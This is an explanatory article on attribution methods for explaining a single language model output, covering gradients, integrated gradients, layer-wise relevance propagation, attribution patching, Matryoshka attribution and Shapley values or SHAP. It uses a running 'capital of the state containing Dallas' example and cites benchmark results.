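# Explaining a single language model output with attribution methods, from saliency maps to attribution graphs

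## What is asked when one output of a language model is attributed?

When a language model responds to a prompt with a word, an attribution method explains that output by scoring how much each word of the prompt, or each of many components inside the model, contributed to it. The set of scores is called an attribution. Developers use attributions to debug models, and auditors use them to check what a decision was based on. Researchers developed many of the older methods for image classifiers, where the scores showed which pixels mattered, and later applied them to text. A newer group of methods, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, traces an output back through the model's internal components.

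Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this prompt to test whether the model goes through an internal "Texas" step before answering. The answer alone cannot show this, because a model that had memorised a similar sentence would also produce "Austin".

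### From the prompt to a next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. It then keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 4,096 numbers at each position and 32 layers that add to them in turn.

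Each layer has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. For every position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions. At the word "is", attention can bring in information about "Dallas" and "capital". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the model's neurons.

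Both parts add their output to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each attention and MLP layer added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

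After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state $h$ with a stored vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The result, $z_y = h \cdot W_y$, is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Only the logits at the last position are used to predict the next token, because only that position has access to the whole prompt. The software around the model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred runs, each with its own logits. If the software draws at random, an attribution can explain the probability of "Austin" but not why it was drawn.

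The final state in the first formula is a sum, so the logit is too, and one can calculate how much each layer added to it. Dividing the logit among the input tokens is harder, because what each layer adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier layers did with all the tokens. No term in the sum belongs to "Dallas" alone, so one has to decide what counts as its share before calculating it.

### The target: which number the scores explain

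*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, concludes that no attribution is free of assumptions. An attribution for a language model answers a definite question only once someone has chosen the number to explain, the parts to score, and the situation to compare with the real one.

The number being explained is called the target, and most attribution methods need exactly one. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* about weather models, which predict many quantities at once. A language model likewise produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so there are many possible targets.

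Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute size of the "Austin" logit is a poor target for the question "why Austin?". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the raw logit of the predicted token is around −100. A method that divides up that number mostly explains an arbitrary offset. We can fix this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, or by using the log-probability, $\log p_{\text{Austin}} = z_{\text{Austin}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, whose second term compares "Austin" with everything else the model could have produced.

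"Why Austin and not Sacramento?" calls for the difference between two logits. The shared sum in the softmax cancels, which leaves

$$z_{\text{Austin}} - z_{\text{Sacramento}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Austin}}}{p_{\text{Sacramento}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that blanking out "capital" lowers the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" by 4 each, while blanking out "Dallas" lowers the logit of "Austin" by 5 and leaves the logit of "Sacramento" unchanged. If the target is the logit of "Austin", "capital" scores 4 and "Dallas" scores 5. If the target is instead the "Austin" logit minus the "Sacramento" logit, "Dallas" still scores 5, but "capital" scores 0 because it raises both logits equally. Only the target has changed, and "capital" still matters to the answer.

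*Contrastive Projection* (2026) traces contrastive explanation to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen (1980) and Peter Lipton (1990). Such an explanation addresses why something happened rather than a chosen alternative, called the foil, and the foil determines what counts as an answer. Yin and Neubig (2022) brought the idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They argued that one next-token choice settles grammar, tense and meaning at once, so a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of them. In their example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "from" rules out verbs without "-ing", but "dog" matters for explaining "barking" over "crying", and "stop" matters for explaining "barking" over "walking".

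The choice of foil affects the scores, so it needs as much thought as the rest of the question. If "Houston" replaces "Sacramento" as the foil for "Austin", the score for "Dallas" should fall and the score for "capital" should rise, because Austin and Houston are both in Texas but only Austin is a state capital.

Neither foil helps explain why the model produced a city name at all, because all three candidates are cities. The model could have continued with "a", "not" or "located", so the target has to compare city names as a group with such words. One option is $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the total probability of all tokens that begin a city name. Someone has to decide which city names to include. *ADAG* (2026) instead uses the sum of the model's few highest logits. This sum covers whatever tokens the model was close to producing, so if the top candidates for the Dallas prompt included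 both "Austin" and "a", the scores would mix the reasons for both.

The target can also lie inside the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) takes as its target the score of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. The motivating case is a model that is given toxic text and continues with a harmless word. An explanation of that word may leave out how the model recognised the toxicity.

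Longer answers are harder to attribute. The target can be the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, but each token of the answer is also part of the input for the next. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing internal computation handle one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to summarise. "One output" in this field therefore usually means one token.

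### The parts and the baseline

An attribution method can score parts of the input, which may be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt, or parts of the model, such as layers, neurons or features. Here, a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, though much of the older literature uses the word for a part of the input. The scores don't show the influence of anything left unscored. For example, if a hidden instruction precedes the user's question and only the question's words are scored, any effect the instruction had on the answer will not show up.

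The size of the parts being scored also matters. In the Dallas prompt, "state" and "Dallas" work together, since neither alone identifies Texas as the place whose capital is wanted. One score per token cannot show this joint effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes alternatives that score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer phrases, though they make the explanation longer.

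Then there is the comparison. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the score of token $i$ as

$$\alpha_i = z_y(x) - z_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same prompt with token $i$ replaced by something that stands for its absence. That replacement prompt is the baseline. In a text, absence has no natural meaning. One can cut "Dallas" out, which leaves the broken phrase "the state containing is". One can put a blank in its place. Or one can write "Oakland", which makes a perfectly good prompt with a different correct answer, Sacramento. The blank measures what naming Dallas adds compared with naming nothing. "Oakland" measures what naming Dallas adds compared with another American city, and whatever the two have in common drops out.

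Madsen and colleagues add that the comparison is meaningful only if the model saw prompts with such gaps during training, since otherwise its response to the gap is unreliable. They have an interest in this point because they work at Guide Labs, which trains its own model on masked text for this reason, but the concern applies to any model. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is not in itself a defect, because researchers can use different baselines to answer different questions. It becomes a defect when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. By the same reasoning, two attributions of "Austin" conflict only if they share a target, a set of parts and a baseline.

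A foil is another output for the same prompt, while a baseline is another prompt. We can answer "Why Austin and not Sacramento?" by comparing the two logits for the prompt containing "Dallas". To answer "What would the model have answered for Oakland?", we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and run the model again.

### Three families and the access they need

Gradient methods use calculus to find how fast the target changes in response to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. They need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

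Deletion methods remove or replace parts of the prompt, run the model again and measure how the target changes. They need only access to the model's input and output text. Token probabilities help a great deal, though, because without them one has to estimate the target from repeated answers.

Methods that build graphs of internal features trace the target back through the model's layers to the prompt, showing which features contributed to which. They need the model's weights and a trained transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced attribution graphs, warns that training the kind of transcoder it uses can take significant resources and effort up front, though later graphs can reuse the same transcoder. Some related methods, such as *ADAG*,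 avoid this training by using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features.

Access to the model often determines which method is used. Companies that sell access to a model commonly keep its internals closed, so outside users can only use deletion. The families also differ in what they can show at best. Barez and colleagues note that scores on the input indicate which parts of it matter, but not necessarily how the model processes them. A high score for "Dallas" is equally consistent with a model that works out "Texas" first and one that has memorised the pair "Dallas" and "Austin".

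### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Most people shown the Dallas prompt with "capital", "state" and "Dallas" highlighted would find the explanation convincing, because they would use those words to work out the answer themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could already tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

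An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

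A faithful explanation of one output covers only that output. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that traces a single query from work that looks for the components behind a whole capability, which researchers define by a set of many queries. An attribution for the Dallas prompt is the first kind. Researchers need separate evidence to determine whether the model handles Oakland, or the same question in French, in the same way. They also need separate evidence to determine where the model learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, which is the subject of training-data attribution.

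If we ask the model why it said "Austin", its reply is a new output, generated token by token from a longer prompt. Madsen and colleagues stress that ordinary training does nothing to tie such text to the computation behind the first answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) goes further and argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones. If the model instead writes out its reasoning before it answers, those tokens are already in the text when it computes the logit of "Austin". They can therefore influence the logit, and an attribution method can score them like any other part of the input. Sun cautions that even then a coherent chain of reasoning may justify an answer that the model reached on other grounds.

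## What do gradients and integrated gradients say about which words mattered?

The gradient of the target is the simplest attribution to compute, given the model's weights. It consists of the target's derivative with respect to each number that enters the model. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes all of these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input.

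### From pixels to tokens

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients in this way to explain image classifiers. They began with a linear model, which scores a class as $S(I) = w \cdot I + b$ for an image $I$. In such a model, the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

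$$S(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The absolute values of these derivatives form a saliency map. The highest values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. The maps fell on the pictured object often enough to help locate it, although the training images had no object positions marked. But a classifier can also rely on the background, so a map that falls on the object is not necessarily faithful.

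Nobody can change the word "Dallas" slightly. For text, researchers therefore take the derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, which in a model like Gaperon means 4,096 derivatives per token. To get one score per token, they have to combine these somehow. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $g_i$ for the list of derivatives of the target with respect to it. The two most common choices are the gradient norm and gradient times input:

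$$\|g_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_d g_{i,d}^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_d g_{i,d}\, x_{i,d}$$

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "Dallas" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (1, 2), while "state" has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient (1, 0). The gradient norm is about 2.2 for "Dallas" and 1 for "state". Gradient times input is 2 − 2 = 0 for "Dallas" and 1 for "state". The two methods use the same derivatives but rank the words in opposite orders.

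The gradient norm measures how strongly the target would respond to a small change of the embedding in the most effective direction. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports "Austin" from one that counts against it. Gradient times input can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the model stayed linear along the way, so its implicit baseline is a zero embedding.

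Both methods also work when the target is a difference between two logits, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the versions that Yin and Neubig defined. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the gradient times input score for the difference between the "Austin" and "Sacramento" logits equals the "Austin" score minus the "Sacramento" score. Norms don't subtract this way, so a token with a norm of 5 for each logit could have any norm from 0 to 10 for the difference.

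Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show how much the methods can differ on a real sentence. In a film review, the gradient norm ranked the token "eastwood" highest, while gradient times input ranked it lowest. To find out which ranking to trust, they added made-up tokens to the training data of text classifiers and made the correct label depend on the presence or order of these tokens. The trained classifiers then got nearly every planted example right, whereas classifiers without this training performed at chance, so the trained classifiers must have been using the planted tokens. They measured each method's precision as the share of planted tokens among its one or two highest-scoring tokens.

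For BERT, a Google transformer, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests and never fell below 0.87. Gradient times input scored between 0.29 and 0.59. Averaging the derivatives, as some earlier researchers had done, was no better. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient times input found single planted tokens every time, and the norm did poorly when the label depended on two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. They tested only classifiers with two labels and trained each model once, so the result does not establish that the norm is better for a model that writes text. It does show that the better formula can depend on the model, which is a reason not to choose one by habit.

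### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a failure that affects both formulas. Their example is a network with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the output of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Researchers call this flattening saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is $0 \times 2 = 0$, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

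Language models saturate in several places, including the output probability. If a model gives "Austin" a probability $p$ of 0.999, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the "Austin" logit is $1 - p$, or 0.001. This shrinks every prompt token's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In a two-label classifier, switching between logit and probability also multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and Bastings and colleagues found that the switch hardly affected the gradient methods.

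Saturation inside the model distorts the scores more. When attention places a weight $s$ of 0.99 on one position, the derivative of that weight with respect to its pre-softmax score is $s(1 - s)$, or about 0.01. The words that caused the model to attend to that position then get almost no attribution through the attention weight, while words that influence the output in other ways keep theirs.

### Integrated gradients

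Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by looking at the gradient along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, and let the input move in a straight line, $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the output $F$ changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding up these changes from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in the output:

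$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha}_{\text{score of input } i}$$

Each input's score is thus the distance it moved multiplied by its average gradient along the path. For the network above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

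The plain gradient of 0 is correct because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a small change in $x$ at $x = 2$ doesn't affect the output. Integrated gradients instead account for how much the output differs from its value at the baseline, so a high score for "Dallas" doesn't mean that small edits to the word would change the answer.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points, or steps, on the path. With one step, the method is the gradient at the input times the difference from the baseline. On the toy network, this evaluates the gradient only at $x = 2$ and gives 0. Five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96.

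### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. Integrated gradients satisfy all of these:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one place and the outputs differ, that place gets a score other than zero.
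- Dummy (also called sensitivity (b)): an input that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their internals differ.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two inputs that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the prompt and the baseline, get equal scores.

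The toy network shows plain gradients failing sensitivity. Several rival methods that pass modified gradients backwards fail either sensitivity or implementation invariance.

Any smooth path from baseline to input gives scores that satisfy completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that also respects symmetry. They acknowledge that averaging over many paths can satisfy the same axioms. Shapley values, a method from game theory, do this by switching inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averaging over every possible order.

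Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line between them, so integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Shapley values give each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey note that every proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms guarantee that credit is assigned consistently, but using the straight line to divide it is still a choice.

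### What goes wrong with text

A black image is a natural baseline for an image classifier because it is a valid input that contains no objects. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings made entirely of zeros. They acknowledge that no real text has such embeddings, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an all-zero embedding represents a word with no importance. With this baseline, they found that a network for classifying questions reasonably treated "how many" as a sign that the answer would be a number. It had also learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which a developer would want to fix.

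Other possible baselines are the average embedding, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that marks blanks in BERT's training. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, the choice of baseline changed the result drastically. On long film reviews with one planted token, and with the logit as target, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.59 with the zero baseline, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with padding. On short reviews, padding was the best of the three at 0.79, and zero the worst at 0.29. The mask token was usually the best choice, but models trained only to predict the next token generally do not have one. Even with the mask token, integrated gradients did much worse than the plain gradient norm.

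The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. This works if the target is the probability of "Austin", which is tiny for a blank prompt. But suppose the target is the log-probability, and it is −12 for the blank prompt and −0.2 for the real one. The scores then divide up the difference of 11.8, part of which comes from having any English text at all.

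The straight path also passes through points that are not the embedding of any word, such as the point halfway between zero and the embedding of "Dallas", or halfway between "Dallas" and "Oakland". This is less of a problem for images, because a photograph at half brightness is still a photograph. Training has not prepared the model for these in-between embeddings, so its gradients there may not reflect how it handles real text. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against Shapley values, whose mixtures of input and baseline may look like nothing in the training data, but it applies at least as strongly to their own method when the input is text.

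Using too few steps adds error, but adding more cannot correct for a poor path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, more steps are needed. Bastings and colleagues saw almost no improvement in precision beyond 100 steps. With the zero baseline on BERT, even 1,000 steps gave the same precision as gradient times input, which takes only one step.

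Integrated gradients produce a score for every number in an embedding. Researchers usually add these up to get one score per token, so large positive and negative values can cancel. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that multiplying by the input makes an image's outlines appear in the map almost regardless of the model's weights. In text, the summing largely removes that effect, and the scores changed when the researchers randomised the weights.

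### Changing the backward pass for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and passes it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. Some steps in a transformer have no such proportion. Attention, for example, multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weight and the content at the position it attends to.

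*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) provides rules for these steps. For a product $a \times b$, gradient times input assigns the full value $ab$ to each factor, which counts it twice. AttnLRP gives each factor half. For the softmax that produces the attention weights, it uses a linear approximation at the actual values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the method amounts to gradient times input with altered derivatives at the products, normalisation steps and nonlinear functions. It therefore needs about as much computation as one backward pass, according to Achtibat and colleagues, and far less than integrated gradients. They applied it to models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b.

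An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so it passes no credit back through the softmax (*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, 2025). In the Dallas prompt, CP-LRP would credit "Dallas" for the information that attention copied from it, but would not credit any word for directing attention there. AttnLRP splits the credit between supplying the information and directing attention to it.

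The half-and-half rule violates implementation invariance because it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. If a network computes $(a \times b) \times c$, the rule gives $c$ half of the result and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. If it computes $a \times (b \times c)$, then $a$ gets half. Someone who wants to know how this particular network reached its answer may accept such scores, but they depend on the network's internal structure as well as its input and output.

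Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed for models that generate text, combines gradients with attention. In each layer, the attention output at the last position is a weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the content from position $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its weight. The method takes the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit with respect to this output and scores position $i$ as

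$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\lambda_i \, w \cdot v_i\right)$$

It adds these scores over several layers, rescales them, and repeats the calculation for each new token. For $\lambda_i$, Huang and Chan rescale the similarity scores underlying the model's attention weights to lie between 0 and 1. This spreads the attribution more evenly over the prompt than using the attention weights themselves, which tend to concentrate on a few tokens.

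These choices make the scores harder to interpret. The ReLU removes evidence against the output, so a word that made "Austin" less likely scores zero, just like an irrelevant one. With altered weights, the scores no longer add up to any change in the logit. In the later layers, $v_i$ also contains information that earlier layers moved to position $i$ from other words, so a high score measures the importance of the position and only indirectly that of the word there.

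### Heads, neurons and other internal parts

The same arithmetic can score quantities other than embeddings, such as neuron activations. Suppose we want to find which neurons raise the logit for "Austin" relative to the logit for "Sacramento". The direct approach is to run the Dallas prompt, replace one neuron's value with its value on the Oakland prompt, and measure how the difference between the two logits changes. This takes a separate run for each neuron, and large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons at every position.

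Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. If $h$ is a component's value and $T$ the target, its score is

$$\left(h_{\text{Dallas}} - h_{\text{Oakland}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{Dallas}}$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every component in the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this method is gradient times input, which researchers on model internals had rediscovered and renamed. It has the same weakness to saturation. The Oakland prompt also serves as the baseline, so researchers using the method don't have to find a blank one, provided the two prompts line up token by token.

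Averaging gradients between the two prompts gives integrated gradients for components. The mathematically correct version, conductance, moves the input along the path between the prompts in small steps and, at each step, multiplies the component's change by the gradient at that point. A common shortcut multiplies the component's total change by its average gradient. The results differ if the component changes mostly on one stretch of the path, but in tests by Arora and colleagues the two versions scored almost the same on average, 0.83 and 0.82.

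Those tests used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with 12 model-task pairs. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark keeps a top-ranked share of them, replaces the outputs of the rest with their values from the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original difference between the two logits remains. This measure is 0 when the difference is the same as with everything replaced, and 1 when it is the same as in the intact model. The final score is the area under the curve that plots this measure against the share kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

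Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka attribution, learns a ranking of components by training on this kind of task. Each training step draws a random number $k$ and a pair of prompts. It turns the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, and uses them to blend each component's own value with its value from the contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the blended model keeps the original answer. Because $k$ varies, the components chosen for a small $k$ are always among those chosen for a larger one, like nested dolls. The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives, on average, integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus a constant.

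| Method | Backward passes per task | Average score (validation data) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 |
| Matryoshka attribution, trained 10 times longer | 5,000 | 2.30 |

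Averaging ten gradients instead of using one nearly triples the score, but averaging thirty gives no further improvement. AttnLRP does as well as the average of ten with about as much computation as a single gradient. Replacing components one at a time, which attribution patching is meant to approximate, scored 0.92 below Matryoshka attribution on the test data and also scored below ten-step integrated gradients. Exact measurements of single components can therefore be a poor guide to which components work well as a group. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly on the MLP layers, and much less on attention heads.

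A score above 1 needs careful interpretation because it means the partial model favours the right answer more strongly than the intact model does. This can happen when the replaced components were reducing the model's preference for that answer. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and note that the area mostly reflects large subsets. They added a second measure that rewards small subsets for keeping the right answer ahead. On that measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and did slightly worse for others.

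Arora and colleagues also cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that any method satisfying both completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients do, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to small changes to the input. Matryoshka attribution satisfies neither property, because only the order of its scores matters. However, it learns a single ranking from a whole dataset of prompt pairs, so the ranking shows which components the model uses for a task such as subtraction, not which ones produced a particular answer. To explain individual outputs, Arora and colleagues propose training another network to produce scores for each prompt.

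## How do SHAP and deletion methods divide an output among parts of the prompt?

Leave-one-out, the simplest deletion method, removes one part of the prompt at a time and scores that part by how much the target drops. A context of 98 sentences takes 98 runs, plus one for the intact prompt.

Leave-one-out fails when parts of the prompt overlap or depend on each other. Suppose a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas using only two sentences, A and B. The target is 1 when the model's output is certain to be "Austin" and 0 when the prompt gives no information about the answer. In one prompt, A and B both give the whole answer in different words, so either one is enough. In another, A says that Dallas is in Texas and B says that Austin is the capital of Texas, so the model needs both.

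| Sentences left in the prompt | Target if one is enough | Target if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either sentence A or sentence B is enough for the answer, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there. Each scores 0, even though removing both would eliminate the answer. If the model needs both sentences, removing either one takes the target from 1 to 0. Each then scores 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the two sentences together raised the target by only 1.

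Repeated facts are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about long reports and filings, where a sentence often restates a number from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had such a copy outside the place annotators had marked as evidence. The researchers then tested four models on pages that contained a fact and its copies. Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers survived when only the marked place was covered, compared with 20–53% when every copy was covered. For 41–56% of the correct answers, removing one place at a time would therefore have made the evidence look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model.

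### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Applied to a prompt, the method adds the parts one at a time and credits each part with the resulting change in the target. To handle overlap, it averages each part's credit over every possible order. Suppose either of two sentences, A and B, is enough to raise the target from 0 to 1. Whichever is added first gets 1, and the other gets 0. If the model needs both sentences, the one added second gets the 1 instead. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders, so A and B get ½ each in both cases.

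For $n$ parts, let $N$ be the full set and $v(S)$ the target when only the parts in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the parts in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those parts come before $i$ in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms already familiar from integrated gradients: completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The scores now add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

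The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, also explains why both cases give each sentence ½. If a target is 1 when every part in some group is present and 0 otherwise, parts outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and parts inside it share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Any target is a weighted sum of targets like this, so linearity determines its scores. When the model needs both sentences, the group is A and B, and each gets ½. When either sentence is enough, the target is the one for A alone, plus the one for B alone, minus the one for the pair, so A gets 1 − ½ = ½.

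Shapley values thus credit redundant clues, which leave-one-out misses. But someone who sees only ½ and ½ can't tell whether deleting A would destroy the answer or leave it untouched. An interaction score for the pair supplies this information:

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between two parts of a prompt is +1 when the model needs both and −1 when either alone is enough. In a longer prompt, researchers average this value over the sets of other parts that could be present.

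Such combinations are common in language. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" mean a beginner only together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which hides the double negative.

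Even a correct interaction score can't show which of two copies of a fact the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that if parts A and B of the prompt state the same fact, the results of masking A, B or both don't depend on which one the model used.

### SHAP and the number of runs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on Shapley values. They considered explanations that take the form of a simple additive model,

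$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing methods have this form. One is LIME, which removes random sets of parts and fits a linear model to the results. They then proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with three properties. The explanation matches the real output when all parts are present, and absent parts get zero. The third property, consistency, concerns changes to the model: if a part's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score must not fall.

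The theorem takes the function $v$ as given, so it does not settle how to remove a word.

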